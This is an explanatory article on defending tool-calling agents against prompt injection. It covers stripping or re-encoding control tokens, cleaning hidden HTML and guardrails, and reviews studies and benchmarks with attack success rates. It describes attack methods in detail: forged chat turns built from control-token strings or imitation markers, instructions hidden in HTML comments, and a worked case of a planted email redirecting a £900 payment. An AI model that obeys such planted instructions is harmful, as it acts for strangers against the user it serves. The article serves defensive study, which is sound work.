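# Stripping special syntax and filtering inputs and outputs as defences against prompt injection in tool-calling agents

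## What is prompt injection in a tool-calling agent, and where can a defence act?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes an instruction into text that the model will read, and the model follows it as though it came from the person in charge. The attack matters most for tool-calling agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, such as a mail client or a payment service, and reading the text the tools return. Strangers write much of that text. If an agent with access to a bank account follows a stranger's instruction, it can send money, which is worse than the bad answer a chatbot would give.

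The developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after Riley Goodside posted examples of the problem. In these, GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, was given a text to translate that contained a request to write something else, and the model wrote that instead. Willison took the name from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and careless code pastes them into a query. Two months later, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) studied two kinds of prompt injection in GPT-3, one that hijacks the model's goal and one that makes it reveal its hidden instructions. In these early cases the attacker typed to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker needs no direct access to the system and can instead place instructions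 in material that a model is likely to retrieve while working for somebody else. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it is the form that threatens agents.

### One turn of the agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill that arrived by email. The email gives the amount, £84, and the supplier's account number, but it also contains a request, planted by a stranger, to pay £900 into a different account. In a similar case from AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for agents, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent elsewhere.

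The application first gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools, such as one for searching the mailbox, one for reading an email and one for making a payment. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model "never runs anything on its own"; the application's code runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. Once the code has fetched the email, the model reads the whole conversation, including the email, and writes the next call, which is a payment. If it takes the amount and account number from the planted request instead of the bill, the stranger gets £900. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a call.

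The failure in this example occurs between the two tool calls, when the agent turns text it has read into a request for an action. Each tool works correctly. The mail tool returns the email unchanged, and the payment tool pays the account the agent specifies.

### A single stream of tokens

It is natural to ask why the model does not simply treat the email as something to read and the user's message as something to obey. The answer lies in the form in which the two arrive. A program called the tokenizer turns text into numbered units, or tokens, and the model reads, in the description of Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, one flat sequence of these numbers. A few of the numbers are control tokens, which developers reserve for marking where a message, a role, a tool call or a tool result begins or ends. A chat template is the fixed pattern that joins system, user, assistant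 and tool messages into the one stream, with control tokens between them. (The system message carries the developer's standing instructions; the assistant is the model.)

Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* shows two models trained from the same base that mark the user's turn differently, and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Control tokens therefore work only because a model learns the convention in training. In the example, the bill and the planted request are in the same tool result, and the word "pay" may well be represented by the same number in the email as in the user's message.

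Other technologies have solved this problem by separating commands from data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the telephone network, where the commands that controlled the switches used to travel on the same channel as the voices. A redesign that became standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, so whistling into the receiver no longer had any effect. Parameterised database queries pass the command and the data separately, so the engine never reads the data as a command. Willison hoped in 2022 for something similar in language models, but added a note in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

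David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. A database distinguishes instructions from data, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers who expect a fix as complete as the parameterised query will therefore rely on a protection that does not exist. The comparison seems to explain the cause of prompt injection correctly but to mislead about how it can be fixed.

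Developers train models to treat the roles differently. OpenAI trains models on tasks in which instructions from more and less trusted sources conflict, and reports that this makes them more robust to injections in tool outputs. This protection is useful, but it is a learned tendency that nothing in the token stream enforces.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activity to see how much the role markers matter. They wrapped each of a set of neutral web passages in the markers of five different roles, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Since the words were the same every time, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning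 scored 85 percent on the probe's measure of "own reasoning". The score was 83 percent with all the markers removed, and 85 percent with the whole conversation wrapped in the user's markers. The role the probe detected therefore depended on how the text sounded and hardly at all on the markers.

The finding also holds for attacks on agents. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time when role confusion was lowest and 70 percent when it was highest. In a related test, most of the models obeyed plainly worded planted commands in 0 to 2 percent of runs, though the smallest open model obeyed in 26 percent. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist such commands because their training included similar ones. If so, the low rates are poor evidence of how models would respond to unfamiliar wording.

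### Where a defence can act

If the model cannot reliably keep the two kinds of text apart, a defence outside it has to help. The bill passes through five points where such a defence can act.

The first place a defence can act is where text is encoded into tokens. Developers of open models publish the strings that stand for their control tokens, and an ordinary tokenizer may convert such a string into the real control token even when it occurs in the body of an email. The stranger could then make the email appear to end and a new message from the user appear to begin. Untrusted text written to look like a new message from the system, the user or a tool is called a forged turn. Sanitisation, which means changing untrusted text before anything uses it, can delete or alter these strings. The agent software OpenClaw, for instance, strips the markers of common open models from web pages, emails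 and file contents before they reach the model. Another option is a tokenizer that cannot produce control tokens from untrusted text. Either defence helps with the £900 request only if the request relies on forged markers. Yang and colleagues, who built a tokenizer defence of this sort, note that it does not stop an injection written in plain language.

The next point where a defence can act is just before the model reads the email. A filter here is called an input guardrail, and it may be a detector or a rewriting sanitiser. A detector labels a text as injected or clean and leaves the application to decide what to do. If the application discards the email, the stranger's attack fails, but the electricity bill also goes unpaid. A rewriting sanitiser removes the suspected instructions and passes on the rest. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a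 sanitiser in which a second language model receives the user's task and the tool's output, then cleans the output before the agent sees it. The bill is difficult for any such filter because it is itself a request to pay money into an account, so the filter has to keep one payment request and remove another.

Once the agent proposes a call, in this case a payment of £900 to a particular account, an output guardrail can examine it before it takes effect, so the wording of the email matters less. Bhagwatkar and colleagues placed a second filter at this point to guard against data theft. It removes from a call's arguments any private information that the task does not require. To check a payment, the guardrail needs the correct account number, but in the example the user never gave it, and the supplier's number appears only in the suspect email. The guardrail might still detect the attack if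 the amount is unusual.

The payment tool can also have its own limits. A tool restriction is a rule, enforced outside the model, on which tools an agent may call, with which arguments or on which data. The bank might accept payments only to payees the user has already saved, or refuse payments above £200 unless the user confirms them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against the user's authorisation, and that human approval remain mandatory for payments. Removing the payment tool would stop the stranger, but it would also stop the agent from paying the bill. The same problem arises in 17 percent of the test cases in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), where the tools that the user's task requires are also enough to carry out the attack.

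David C relies most on limits of this kind. In security, a "confused deputy" is a privileged program that someone without its privileges can trick into misusing them. David C thinks language models will always be vulnerable to this, so a designer should assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent can use, and should constrain the tools with ordinary code.

The last place a defence can act is the answer shown to the user. Even if no payment goes out, the agent may report that the supplier has changed its account number, and the user may then pay the stranger by hand. The answer may also contain a link whose address carries details from the mailbox to a stranger's server. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper in which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn of such leaks. They hold that once an agent has read untrusted input,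 that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. An output guardrail can examine the answer, including any links, before the user's software displays it.

### Threat model and measures

A claim that a defence works means little unless it specifies the attacker. Bhagwatkar and colleagues assume an honest user with a legitimate task, and an attacker who can write into what the tools return. Nobody knows beforehand which results are compromised, so the defence has to treat all of them as potentially hostile. A user who tries to trick the agent into breaking its own rules is a different problem. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses the text of a message or document but cannot insert token IDs directly, which matters for the encoding stage. With an open model, the attacker also knows the chat template, so a defence cannot rely on keeping it secret.

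The attacker may know the defence too. Many published tests use a static attack, a fixed set of injection texts written without regard to the defence. An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the defence to revise the attack until it works, which is a harder test and a more realistic one for anything in wide use. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any one specific attack. Knowing the victim helped the attacker much less in their experiments, where correctly naming the user and the model in the planted text raised the success rate from 45.8 to 47.7 percent.

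Three measures recur in this literature. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present. Utility under attack is the share it completes while an injection is present. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

Suppose an agent completes 16 of 20 user tasks when there is no attack. Its benign utility is 80 percent. Pairing each task with five attacker goals gives 100 attacked runs. Suppose that in 30 of these the agent does only what the user asked, in 20 it does what both the user and the attacker asked, in 35 it does only what the attacker asked, and in 15 it does neither. The agent does what the attacker asked in 20 plus 35 runs, so the attack success rate is 55 percent. It does what the user asked in 30 plus 20 runs, so utility under attack is 50 percent.

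Definitions of utility under attack differ on whether to count the 20 runs in which the agent pays both the electricity company and the stranger. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude them by requiring the agent to solve the task without adversarial side effects, which would lower the figure in the example to 30 percent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues include them, because they ask only whether the agent solved the user's task. For an undefended agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they report a benign utility of 83.0 percent, a utility under attack of 50.0 percent and an attack success rate of 57.7 percent. The last two add up to more than 100 percent, so in some runs the agent must have completed both the user's task and the attacker's, which means that a high utility under attack doesn't show that the attacks failed.

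The attack success rate can also mislead on its own. A filter that discards every email reduces the rate to zero for attacks that arrive by email, but the agent can then no longer pay a bill that arrives the same way. The rate is an average over pairs of user tasks and attacker goals that researchers chose, so it doesn't measure the chance that a given user comes to harm. Even a low rate can matter, because an attacker who can email ten thousand people needs to succeed with only a few of them.

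### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

AgentDojo was released in June 2024 with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases across four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each security case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. The injections are placed where an outsider could plausibly write. Ordinary code then checks the final state of the simulated accounts and mailboxes to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were achieved, because a language model judge might be fooled by the same injection. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

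*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark with more cases and a simpler design. It pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, 30 that harm the user directly and 32 that steal data, to make 1,054 cases. Each case gives the agent one prepared tool result containing the injection. The attack succeeds if the agent's next call runs the harmful tool or, for data theft, if the agent both fetches the data and sends it off. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who found flaws in both benchmarks, note that InjecAgent cannot measure utility because it uses prepared tool results. A filter that blanked out every tool result would therefore get a perfect score.

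## What does removing control tokens from untrusted text prevent?

The stranger's email can contain the published marker for a new message as well as the request for £900. The tokenizers of widely used open models turn that marker into a real control token by default.

A typical tokenizer first searches a text for the strings in a table of added tokens and replaces each one with its reserved numeric identifier, then splits the remaining text into fragments of words. It needs the table because a chat template usually produces one long string with the control tokens spelled out as characters, which the tokenizer has to convert back. But the same string also contains untrusted text, such as an email, and has no record of who wrote which characters. If the email contains a control token's marker, the tokenizer converts it exactly as it converts the application's markers.

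The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy drew attention to the danger in 2024, and Willison (2024) worked through an example in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*. By default, the tokenizer for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, encodes the marker that opens the assistant's turn as a single token, number 32001. It can also encode the same characters as six ordinary tokens. The text would look identical in a log, but the model learned to associate only token 32001 with the start of a turn.

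Control tokens are the one part of prompt injection where the comparison with SQL injection holds up well, because a tokenizer is ordinary code with a short list of reserved symbols, and programmers know how to stop untrusted text from producing them. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) found that forged chat templates raised the average attack success rate from 5.18 to 32.05 percent on AgentDojo and from 15.13 to 45.90 percent on InjecAgent.

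### Deleting, masking and escaping the markers

The simplest remedies change the text before tokenization. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version. The system keeps the developer's prompt and the untrusted data apart until a small program, the front end, joins them with reserved tokens. Before joining them, the front end deletes from the data every string that could produce one of those tokens. It repeats the deletion until the text stops changing, since removing one marker can join the characters on either side into another. It also deletes pairs of hash marks, because an imitation marker built from them had worked fairly well in tests.

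Forged turns that used the genuine markers succeeded 96 percent of the time against an undefended Llama-7B and never against the StruQ version. StruQ filters out these markers, but Chen and colleagues also trained the model to ignore instructions in the data. To separate the two effects, they tried nine strings that resemble the genuine markers without matching them. Nearly all of these passed the filter. They succeeded between 61 and 92 percent of the time against the undefended model, and at most 1 percent of the time against the trained model. Deletion therefore stopped exact copies, but the model needed training to resist imitations. Even with that training, an optimised attack succeeded 58 percent of the time.

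Masking replaces each marker with a neutral placeholder, so a reader can still tell that something was there. Escaping keeps the marker legible but changes its characters, for example to full-width versions of the same letters and symbols. Like deletion, both methods need a list of strings to look for.

Some developers rely on escaping that was meant for web pages. Handlebars fills slots in text templates, and Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building applications on language models, uses it as the default format for prompts. A slot in double braces escapes the inserted text for HTML by turning angle brackets, ampersands and quotation marks into codes that a browser displays as text instead of treating as markup. A slot in triple braces inserts the text unchanged. The Handlebars documentation presents double braces as the safe choice. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated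 LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) examines whether they are also safe for prompts.

Whether HTML escaping breaks a model's markers in untrusted text depends on which characters they use. Three of the marker styles that Rashidi examined, including those of ChatML and Llama 3, enclose everything in angle brackets, and HTML escaping broke every marker in them. Two others, Markdown headings and speaker names followed by a colon, contain no character that HTML escaping changes, so they survived intact. Llama 2 mixes angle and square brackets, and one third of its markers survived. These results can be predicted without an experiment by comparing the characters in the markers with those that HTML escaping changes.

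The experiment tested escaping in 5,760 trials on four models. Planted text asked the model either to abandon its task and print a given word or to reveal a secret. The effect was clearest on GPT-4o mini, which resisted some attacks but not others. In the word-printing attack, escaping cut the success rate of Llama 3's style from 56 to 12 percent, while speaker names stayed at 100 percent and Markdown headings at 88. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini obeyed more than 90 percent of the time with or without escaping, and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never obeyed. Each style had only 16 scenarios, so the rates for single styles are rough. The trials went through hosted services, so the markers reached the models as ordinary text. They therefore measured the effect of a marker's appearance, and Rashidi expects escaping to make a larger difference where the tokenizer would turn the marker into a control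 token.

### Encoding the markers as ordinary text

An application can also keep the characters and change how the tokenizer encodes them. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers* documents an option, off by default, that splits a special token's string into ordinary tokens. Willison recommended this option in 2024, but preferred the library's function for filling in chat templates. He thought that function should handle the problem, but wanted to see this confirmed.

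Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and audited the 256 that had a chat template, at least one usable control token and a tokenizer that would load without running the publisher's code. All 256 tokenizers converted a control string in a user's message into the real control token, and 99.6 percent also did so when the message went through the template function.

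With the option switched on, control tokens could still be forged in 56.6 percent of the tokenizers. The option applies only to tokens that the model's publisher has declared special, and 56.2 percent of the models had at least one control token without that label. Forgery remained possible in 84.7 percent of Qwen tokenizers, 72.2 percent of DeepSeek's and 20 percent of Microsoft's, but in none of Meta's, Google's or OpenAI's. The tokens that could most often be forged were those that mark tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. This matters more in an agent than it might in a plain chatbot, because an agent receives most of its untrusted text as tool results.

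A second audit, *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026; not the InjecAgent team), reached much the same conclusion. It examined 400 popular chat models and grouped tokenizers that behave identically into 67 configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the option missed tool or reasoning markers that untrusted text could produce. Qwen3 has six such tokens and DeepSeek-V3.1 has thirteen, while Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss have none. A developer who turns on the option and tests it with the user-turn marker would see it work and might never notice the gap.

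The most thorough remedy is an encoder that cannot produce a control token from text. Mistral's *Control Tokens* describes one. In Mistral's first tokenizer, the markers around a user's message were ordinary strings that anyone could type. Later versions gave each marker a number with no string attached. The software encodes each message separately and then inserts the marker numbers between the encoded messages, so a user who types the old string gets ordinary text. Mistral contrasts this method, which converts a request directly to numbers, with that of Hugging Face's library, which builds a string first. The protection comes from the software that prepares the prompt, so even Mistral's own models can lack it. When Yang and colleagues ran Ministral-3-8B with standard tokenization, planted markers became control tokens.

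Yang and colleagues' method, nameless tokenization, gives any open model with a chat template the same property. They copy the tokenizer and empty the copy's table of added tokens. The copy still splits text into fragments as before, but it can no longer turn any string into a control token. Their program then fills the chat template with placeholders instead of messages, cuts the result wherever the template wrote a marker, and inserts that marker's token ID directly. Everything else, including all message content, goes through the copy.

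The guarantee is easy to state. Let C be the set of control-token numbers that the template uses, and let E(t) be the set of numbers that the encoder produces from a text t. A stranger cannot forge a control token if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t.

An ordinary tokenizer violates this when t is a control token's own string. Nameless tokenization satisfies it by construction, without a list of forbidden strings. Yang and colleagues tested 16,415 altered copies of control strings. By default, 27.3 percent produced a control token, and with the usual option 5.1 percent did. None did under nameless tokenization, and the filters that delete, mask or escape also caught every copy.

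Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder, which encodes the trusted and untrusted parts of a prompt separately. They warn against bypassing the table of added tokens by calling the fragment-splitting component directly. This shortcut works on the marker strings a programmer would naturally test, but it drops leading spaces and returns nothing for emoji, without an error message. Kimi-K2 keeps five of its tool tokens in the ordinary vocabulary, so emptying the table does not remove them, and the encoder has to search for a way to split the text into tokens that avoids all five.

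### What the remedies stop

Yang and colleagues tested whether keeping control tokens out of untrusted text changes what models do. They used Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B, Qwen-3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-20B. On 296 items, the models had to classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether one sentence follows from another, or answer a question about a passage. Planted text told them to print a code instead, and the attack succeeded if the code appeared in the output. The planted instruction stayed the same, and only what came before it varied. The table shows the attack success rates in percent, averaged over the models.

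| What introduces the instruction | No defence | Deletion | Masking | Escaping | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Misspelt markers | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Forged user turn | 99.9 | 74.6 | 77.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Forged system turn | 46.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| Forged tool result | 33.1 | 34.0 | 64.4 | 23.8 | 7.4 |

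A plain injected instruction contains no markers to remove, and it succeeds about 62 percent of the time whatever the defence. Adding misspelt markers raises the rate to 93 percent, even though they never become control tokens. A model seems to respond to text that merely looks like a message boundary.

When an attacker forges a user turn, nameless tokenization leaves the markers in the text as ordinary characters, and the attack succeeds 92.8 percent of the time. The markers' appearance therefore raises the success rate by 30.4 points over a plain instruction. The control tokens add only another 7.1 points, almost all from Ministral-3-8B. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with a differently worded instruction, the control tokens' contribution disappeared. Deletion works better than nameless tokenization against forged user turns because it also removes the markers' appearance.

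Every defence makes forged system turns more successful, and nameless tokenization raises their success rate the most, from 46.9 to 68.0 percent. Genuine control tokens end the user's message and put the instruction in a separate system message, which several of the models did not act on. Without these tokens, the instruction is part of the user's message. The success rate rose from 25.7 to 90.9 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, but fell from 100 to 71.3 percent on Qwen-3.8-27B.

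Nameless tokenization works best against forged tool results, where it cuts the attack success rate from 33.1 to 7.4 percent. Only Ministral-3-8B and Qwen-3.8-27B have a tool role to forge, and the drop comes from Qwen, where the rate fell from 66.2 to 14.5 percent. Masking made Ministral more vulnerable. It never obeyed a forged tool result with the markers intact, but obeyed 76.7 percent of the time when placeholders replaced them. Qwen obeyed the plain instruction 89.9 percent of the time, so an attacker who can no longer forge a tool result on that model still has a more effective method.

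All these figures come from prompts in which the system message only states the task. A careful developer would add a warning, and Yang and colleagues reran the attacks with one. It told the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instruction inside it. The warning stopped nearly every attack on Gemma-4-31B and none on GPT-OSS-20B, so the tokenizer could make little difference on those two. On Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, the warning cut the plain instruction's success rate to 4.1 and 0.0 percent, but a forged user turn still succeeded 98.3 and 99.0 percent of the time, presumably because the models took it for a new message that the warning did not cover. Nameless tokenization reduced the forged turn's success rates to 50.0 and 23.3 percent, and deletion reduced them to 45.3 and 0.7 percent. On Qwen-3.8-27B, nameless tokenization reduced the success rate of forged tool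 results from 53.4 to 0.7 percent, but the plain instruction still worked 65.2 percent of the time.

Removing control tokens matters most when the model already resists plain instructions in untrusted text. A developer who relies on a warning in the system message should strip these tokens, because an attacker can use them to forge a turn that bypasses the warning.

### What deletion costs

Deletion often stops more attacks than nameless tokenization, but the encoder is still useful because some texts contain markers for good reasons. A programmer may ask an agent to debug a chat template, read documentation about one, or search a log of past prompts. An agent whose filter deletes the markers cannot do this work and will have no sign that anything is missing.

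Yang and colleagues measured the harm to legitimate tasks with 200 questions about short transcripts that contained the model's own control tokens. The model had to copy the transcript exactly, name the first control token, count the control tokens, or rewrite the transcript with them blacked out. Models answered 2.2 percent of the questions correctly with deletion, 23.0 percent with masking, 24.1 percent with escaping and 59.9 percent with nameless tokenization. Standard tokenization reached only 8.5 percent, since a model that tries to copy a control token may end its own turn. The transcripts were artificial, and nobody has measured how often such text appears in real work. An agent that pays household bills may almost never encounter it, in which case deletion would do almost no harm.

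Nameless tokenization left every prompt unchanged when the text contained no markers. Accuracy on the ordinary tasks was 88.9 percent, compared with 89.1 percent with no defence, and the difference came from random variation in one model. Zhan and colleagues' encoder also made no changes to the 545 AgentDojo tool outputs they checked.

Training a model to separate instructions from data can prevent more attacks than removing control tokens, but it can also lower accuracy on ordinary tasks. Yang and colleagues tested nameless tokenization on three versions of one model, two of which had received such training. One was trained with ASIDE, which represents instructions and data differently inside the model. Even without nameless tokenization, no attack on this version succeeded more than 0.3 percent of the time, but its accuracy on ordinary tasks was 74.7 percent, compared with 86.1 percent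 for the version without such training. The other was trained with a method that labels each part of the input by its role. For that version, nameless tokenization reduced the success rate of forged user turns from 26.0 to 2.0 percent but raised that of forged system turns from 20.6 to 63.2 percent, so combined defences evidently need to be tested together.

### The same characters under two encodings

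Zhan and colleagues designed their study to isolate the effect of control tokens. They took 400 harmful-action cases and 400 data-theft cases from InjecAgent. For each case, they put a forged system turn into the tool result and prepared two prompts that were identical character for character. The markers were control tokens in one prompt and ordinary text fragments in the other.

Comparing these two prompts directly would not be quite fair, because fragments add between 7 and 33 tokens per case, and an unusual sequence of tokens can change a model's behaviour on its own. The study therefore includes a third, matched version, which keeps the control tokens and breaks up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until it has as many tokens as the fragment version. The effect of the control tokens is the attack success rate in the matched version minus the rate in the fragment version. The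 extra tokens alone lowered the attack success rate by at most 1.7 points on average in any setting.

The next table gives Zhan and colleagues' results. Rates of harmful actions are in percent, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Control tokens (matched) | Ordinary fragments | Role labels in plain words | Gap, harmful actions | Gap, data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 | 50.2 |
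| GLM-4.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 | 0.5 |

On three of the four model families, removing the control tokens from a forged turn lowers its success rate by 39 to 66 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the forged turn without them succeeds less often than an injection with the role labels written in plain words. On Qwen3-8B, removing them lowers the success rate by only 8 points for harmful actions and makes no reliable difference for data theft.

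Qwen3-8B appears to infer from the text what a control token would otherwise have indicated. When Zhan and colleagues switched off the reasoning that the model normally writes before acting, attacks with control tokens succeeded slightly more often, while the success rate of attacks with fragments fell from 75.3 to 35.8 percent, widening the gap to about 50 points. Reasoning therefore made the model more vulnerable to imitations of control tokens, though one might expect it to make a model more careful.

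Control tokens probably get their power from training. A model represents each token by a vector, a learned list of numbers. During instruction training, the vectors of control tokens appear only where a new message really begins, so the model can learn to treat them as reliable signs of one. To test this, Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction training. Before training, one model showed no preference for control tokens and two preferred the fragments. Training shifted all three towards control tokens. In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced each marker's vector with the average of its fragments' vectors, and the attack's success rate fell from 98.2 to 58.4 percent. When they used the vector of a different control token instead, the rate was 96.1 percent.

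The gaps are smaller but in the same direction on AgentDojo, which tests success more strictly. Across 409 pairs of tasks and attacks, control tokens raised attack success by 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. In a separate test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, encoding the markers as fragments reduced attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 22.5 to 6.7 percent, while the share of user tasks completed under attack barely changed.

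On the four models that have markers the usual option misses, control tokens also made a forged tool result built only from those markers more effective, by 9.4 to 19.9 points. A developer who relies on that option therefore doesn't remove this advantage for the attacker.

### Why the two studies weigh the control token differently

According to Yang and colleagues, a marker's appearance contributes far more to an attack's success than its control token does. Zhan and colleagues found that the control token accounts for most of the attack's success on most of their models. Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of models. Both teams measured a small effect on the Qwen model they relied on most, and two of the three large effects were on GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, which only one team tested. But both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B, and the control token's effect on that model was 0.3 points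 in one study and 58.2 in the other.

The prompts and the definitions of success explain more of the difference between the two results. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the models had no tools, and the planted text was in the user's own message, where instructions normally appear. The attack only had to make the model print a code. Llama-3.1-8B did so 99.7 percent of the time when the markers were ordinary text, so control tokens could add at most 0.3 percentage points. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, the planted text arrived in a tool result and had to make the model call a particular tool. The version with fragments succeeded in only 39.7 percent of cases, so the rate could rise much further.

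The test with the warning supports this explanation. The warning made Llama-3.1-8B much harder to attack, and the control token's contribution to a forged user turn rose to 48.3 points (the difference between 98.3 and 50.0 percent), which is not far from 58.2.

Splitting control markers into single characters can prevent many attacks even when it barely changes the measured probability of the attacker's tool call. Deng and colleagues split the markers this way on Qwen3-8B and reported that the probability fell only from 100.00 to 99.99 percent. Zhan and colleagues reproduced that small shift on their own data, but found that the same splitting lowered the attack success rate by 54 points. The probability barely changed because it was measured at a point in the output where the model was already almost certain to make the call.

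The two studies still conflict on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the control tokens from a forged system turn raised its success rate from 25.7 to 90.9 percent in one study and lowered it from 98.2 to 39.7 percent in the other. Neither paper explains the difference. The surrounding prompts differ in so many ways that either result could be typical, so developers will have to test their own agent to find out which applies.

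### A guarantee about identifiers

A developer who runs an open model can guarantee that untrusted text never becomes a control token, regardless of how the model behaves or what the attacker knows. This is possible because the set C is small (4 to 13 members in the models that Yang and colleagues tested) and ordinary code decides which token IDs the model receives. Removing control tokens has no downside on texts that contain no markers, so there is little reason not to do it.

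Nobody can list every text that would persuade a model, the way they can list its control tokens. Zhan and colleagues also tested their defence against an attacker who could search for a substitute for the forbidden markers. The best attacks came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the success rate with no defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, they succeeded 92.2 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent without the defence. Most of the attacks succeeded even though the defence blocked every control token, as guaranteed.

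Hosted models show the same limit. Modern chat formats are supposed to prevent messages from containing real control tokens, but attackers can still imitate them. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) planted requests in tool results, written in the style of a user and surrounded by imitation markers. Claude Opus 5 carried out harmful tasks from AgentDojo's office setting in 29.7 percent of cases when the request came from the tool result and 28.6 percent when it came from the real user. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 47.8 and 49.8 percent. Of the six models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished most clearly between the two sources, but it still followed planted requests 63 percent as often as the user's. The attacker could write any characters into the tool result without a filter, so an application that deletes imitation markers might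 do better.

Deleting markers does not stop text that imitates the style of the user or the model without using any markers. Ye and colleagues planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning, and its success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent when they reworded it to make the same argument in a different style. A tokenizer cannot detect such a style, and a filter that looks for markers would find nothing to delete. If the request for £900 is worded as the user might have worded it, it will pass through even a perfect encoder unchanged.

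## What does cleaning HTML, Markdown, links and invisible characters prevent?

Many companies email their bills as HTML, the markup language of web pages. An encoder that keeps control tokens out of the email leaves the HTML in place, because HTML tags are not control tokens. HTML can hide text from the user while the model still reads it. Markup in the agent's answer is also a risk, because it can include an image, and the user's software may contact a stranger's server to display it. Developers therefore remove hidden text from inputs and clean answers so that displaying them sends no data out.

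### Text that only the model sees

An email program displays only part of an HTML file. It skips comments, which are notes that developers leave in the code, and metadata, such as the summary that a messaging app shows in a link preview. Style rules can also hide a paragraph, shrink it to nothing or match its colour to the background. An agent that receives the raw file reads all of this. If the stranger hides the £900 request in a comment, a user who opens the email to check it will see an ordinary bill for £84.

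In other formats too, the text a person sees can differ from the text an agent reads. *When Skills Lie* (2026) describes this problem in skills, the files that give an agent instructions for a procedure. A user who reviews the formatted version of a skill doesn't see its comments, but the agent reads the raw file, which includes them. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) explains that the text a program extracts from a PDF can differ from the text on the page, for example because a manipulated font displays different letters.

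The usual remedy is to convert the document to visible plain text. For a web page, a program removes the comments, scripts, metadata and any elements that the style rules hide, then passes on the remaining words. Finding the hidden elements is the difficult part, because merely deleting the tags leaves the words of an invisible paragraph in place as ordinary text. To judge colour, size and position, a program has to lay out the page much as a browser would. PhantomLint, a detector that *CrackedPDFs* discusses, instead looks for differences between what the model would receive and what a person would see.

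Deleting comments and metadata, the easy part of cleaning HTML, would have removed only about 12 percent of the injections that *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found in the bodies of real web pages. About 4.7 percent were in HTML comments, 4.2 percent in JavaScript comments and 2.9 percent in metadata tags.

Much hidden text is legitimate. Web developers add some visually hidden labels for screen readers to read aloud to blind users, and they give images alternative text for the same reason. If an electricity company puts the amount due, £84, in a picture and repeats it only in the alternative text, a converter that drops this text also drops the amount. An agent asked to repair a web page needs the page's comments and tags.

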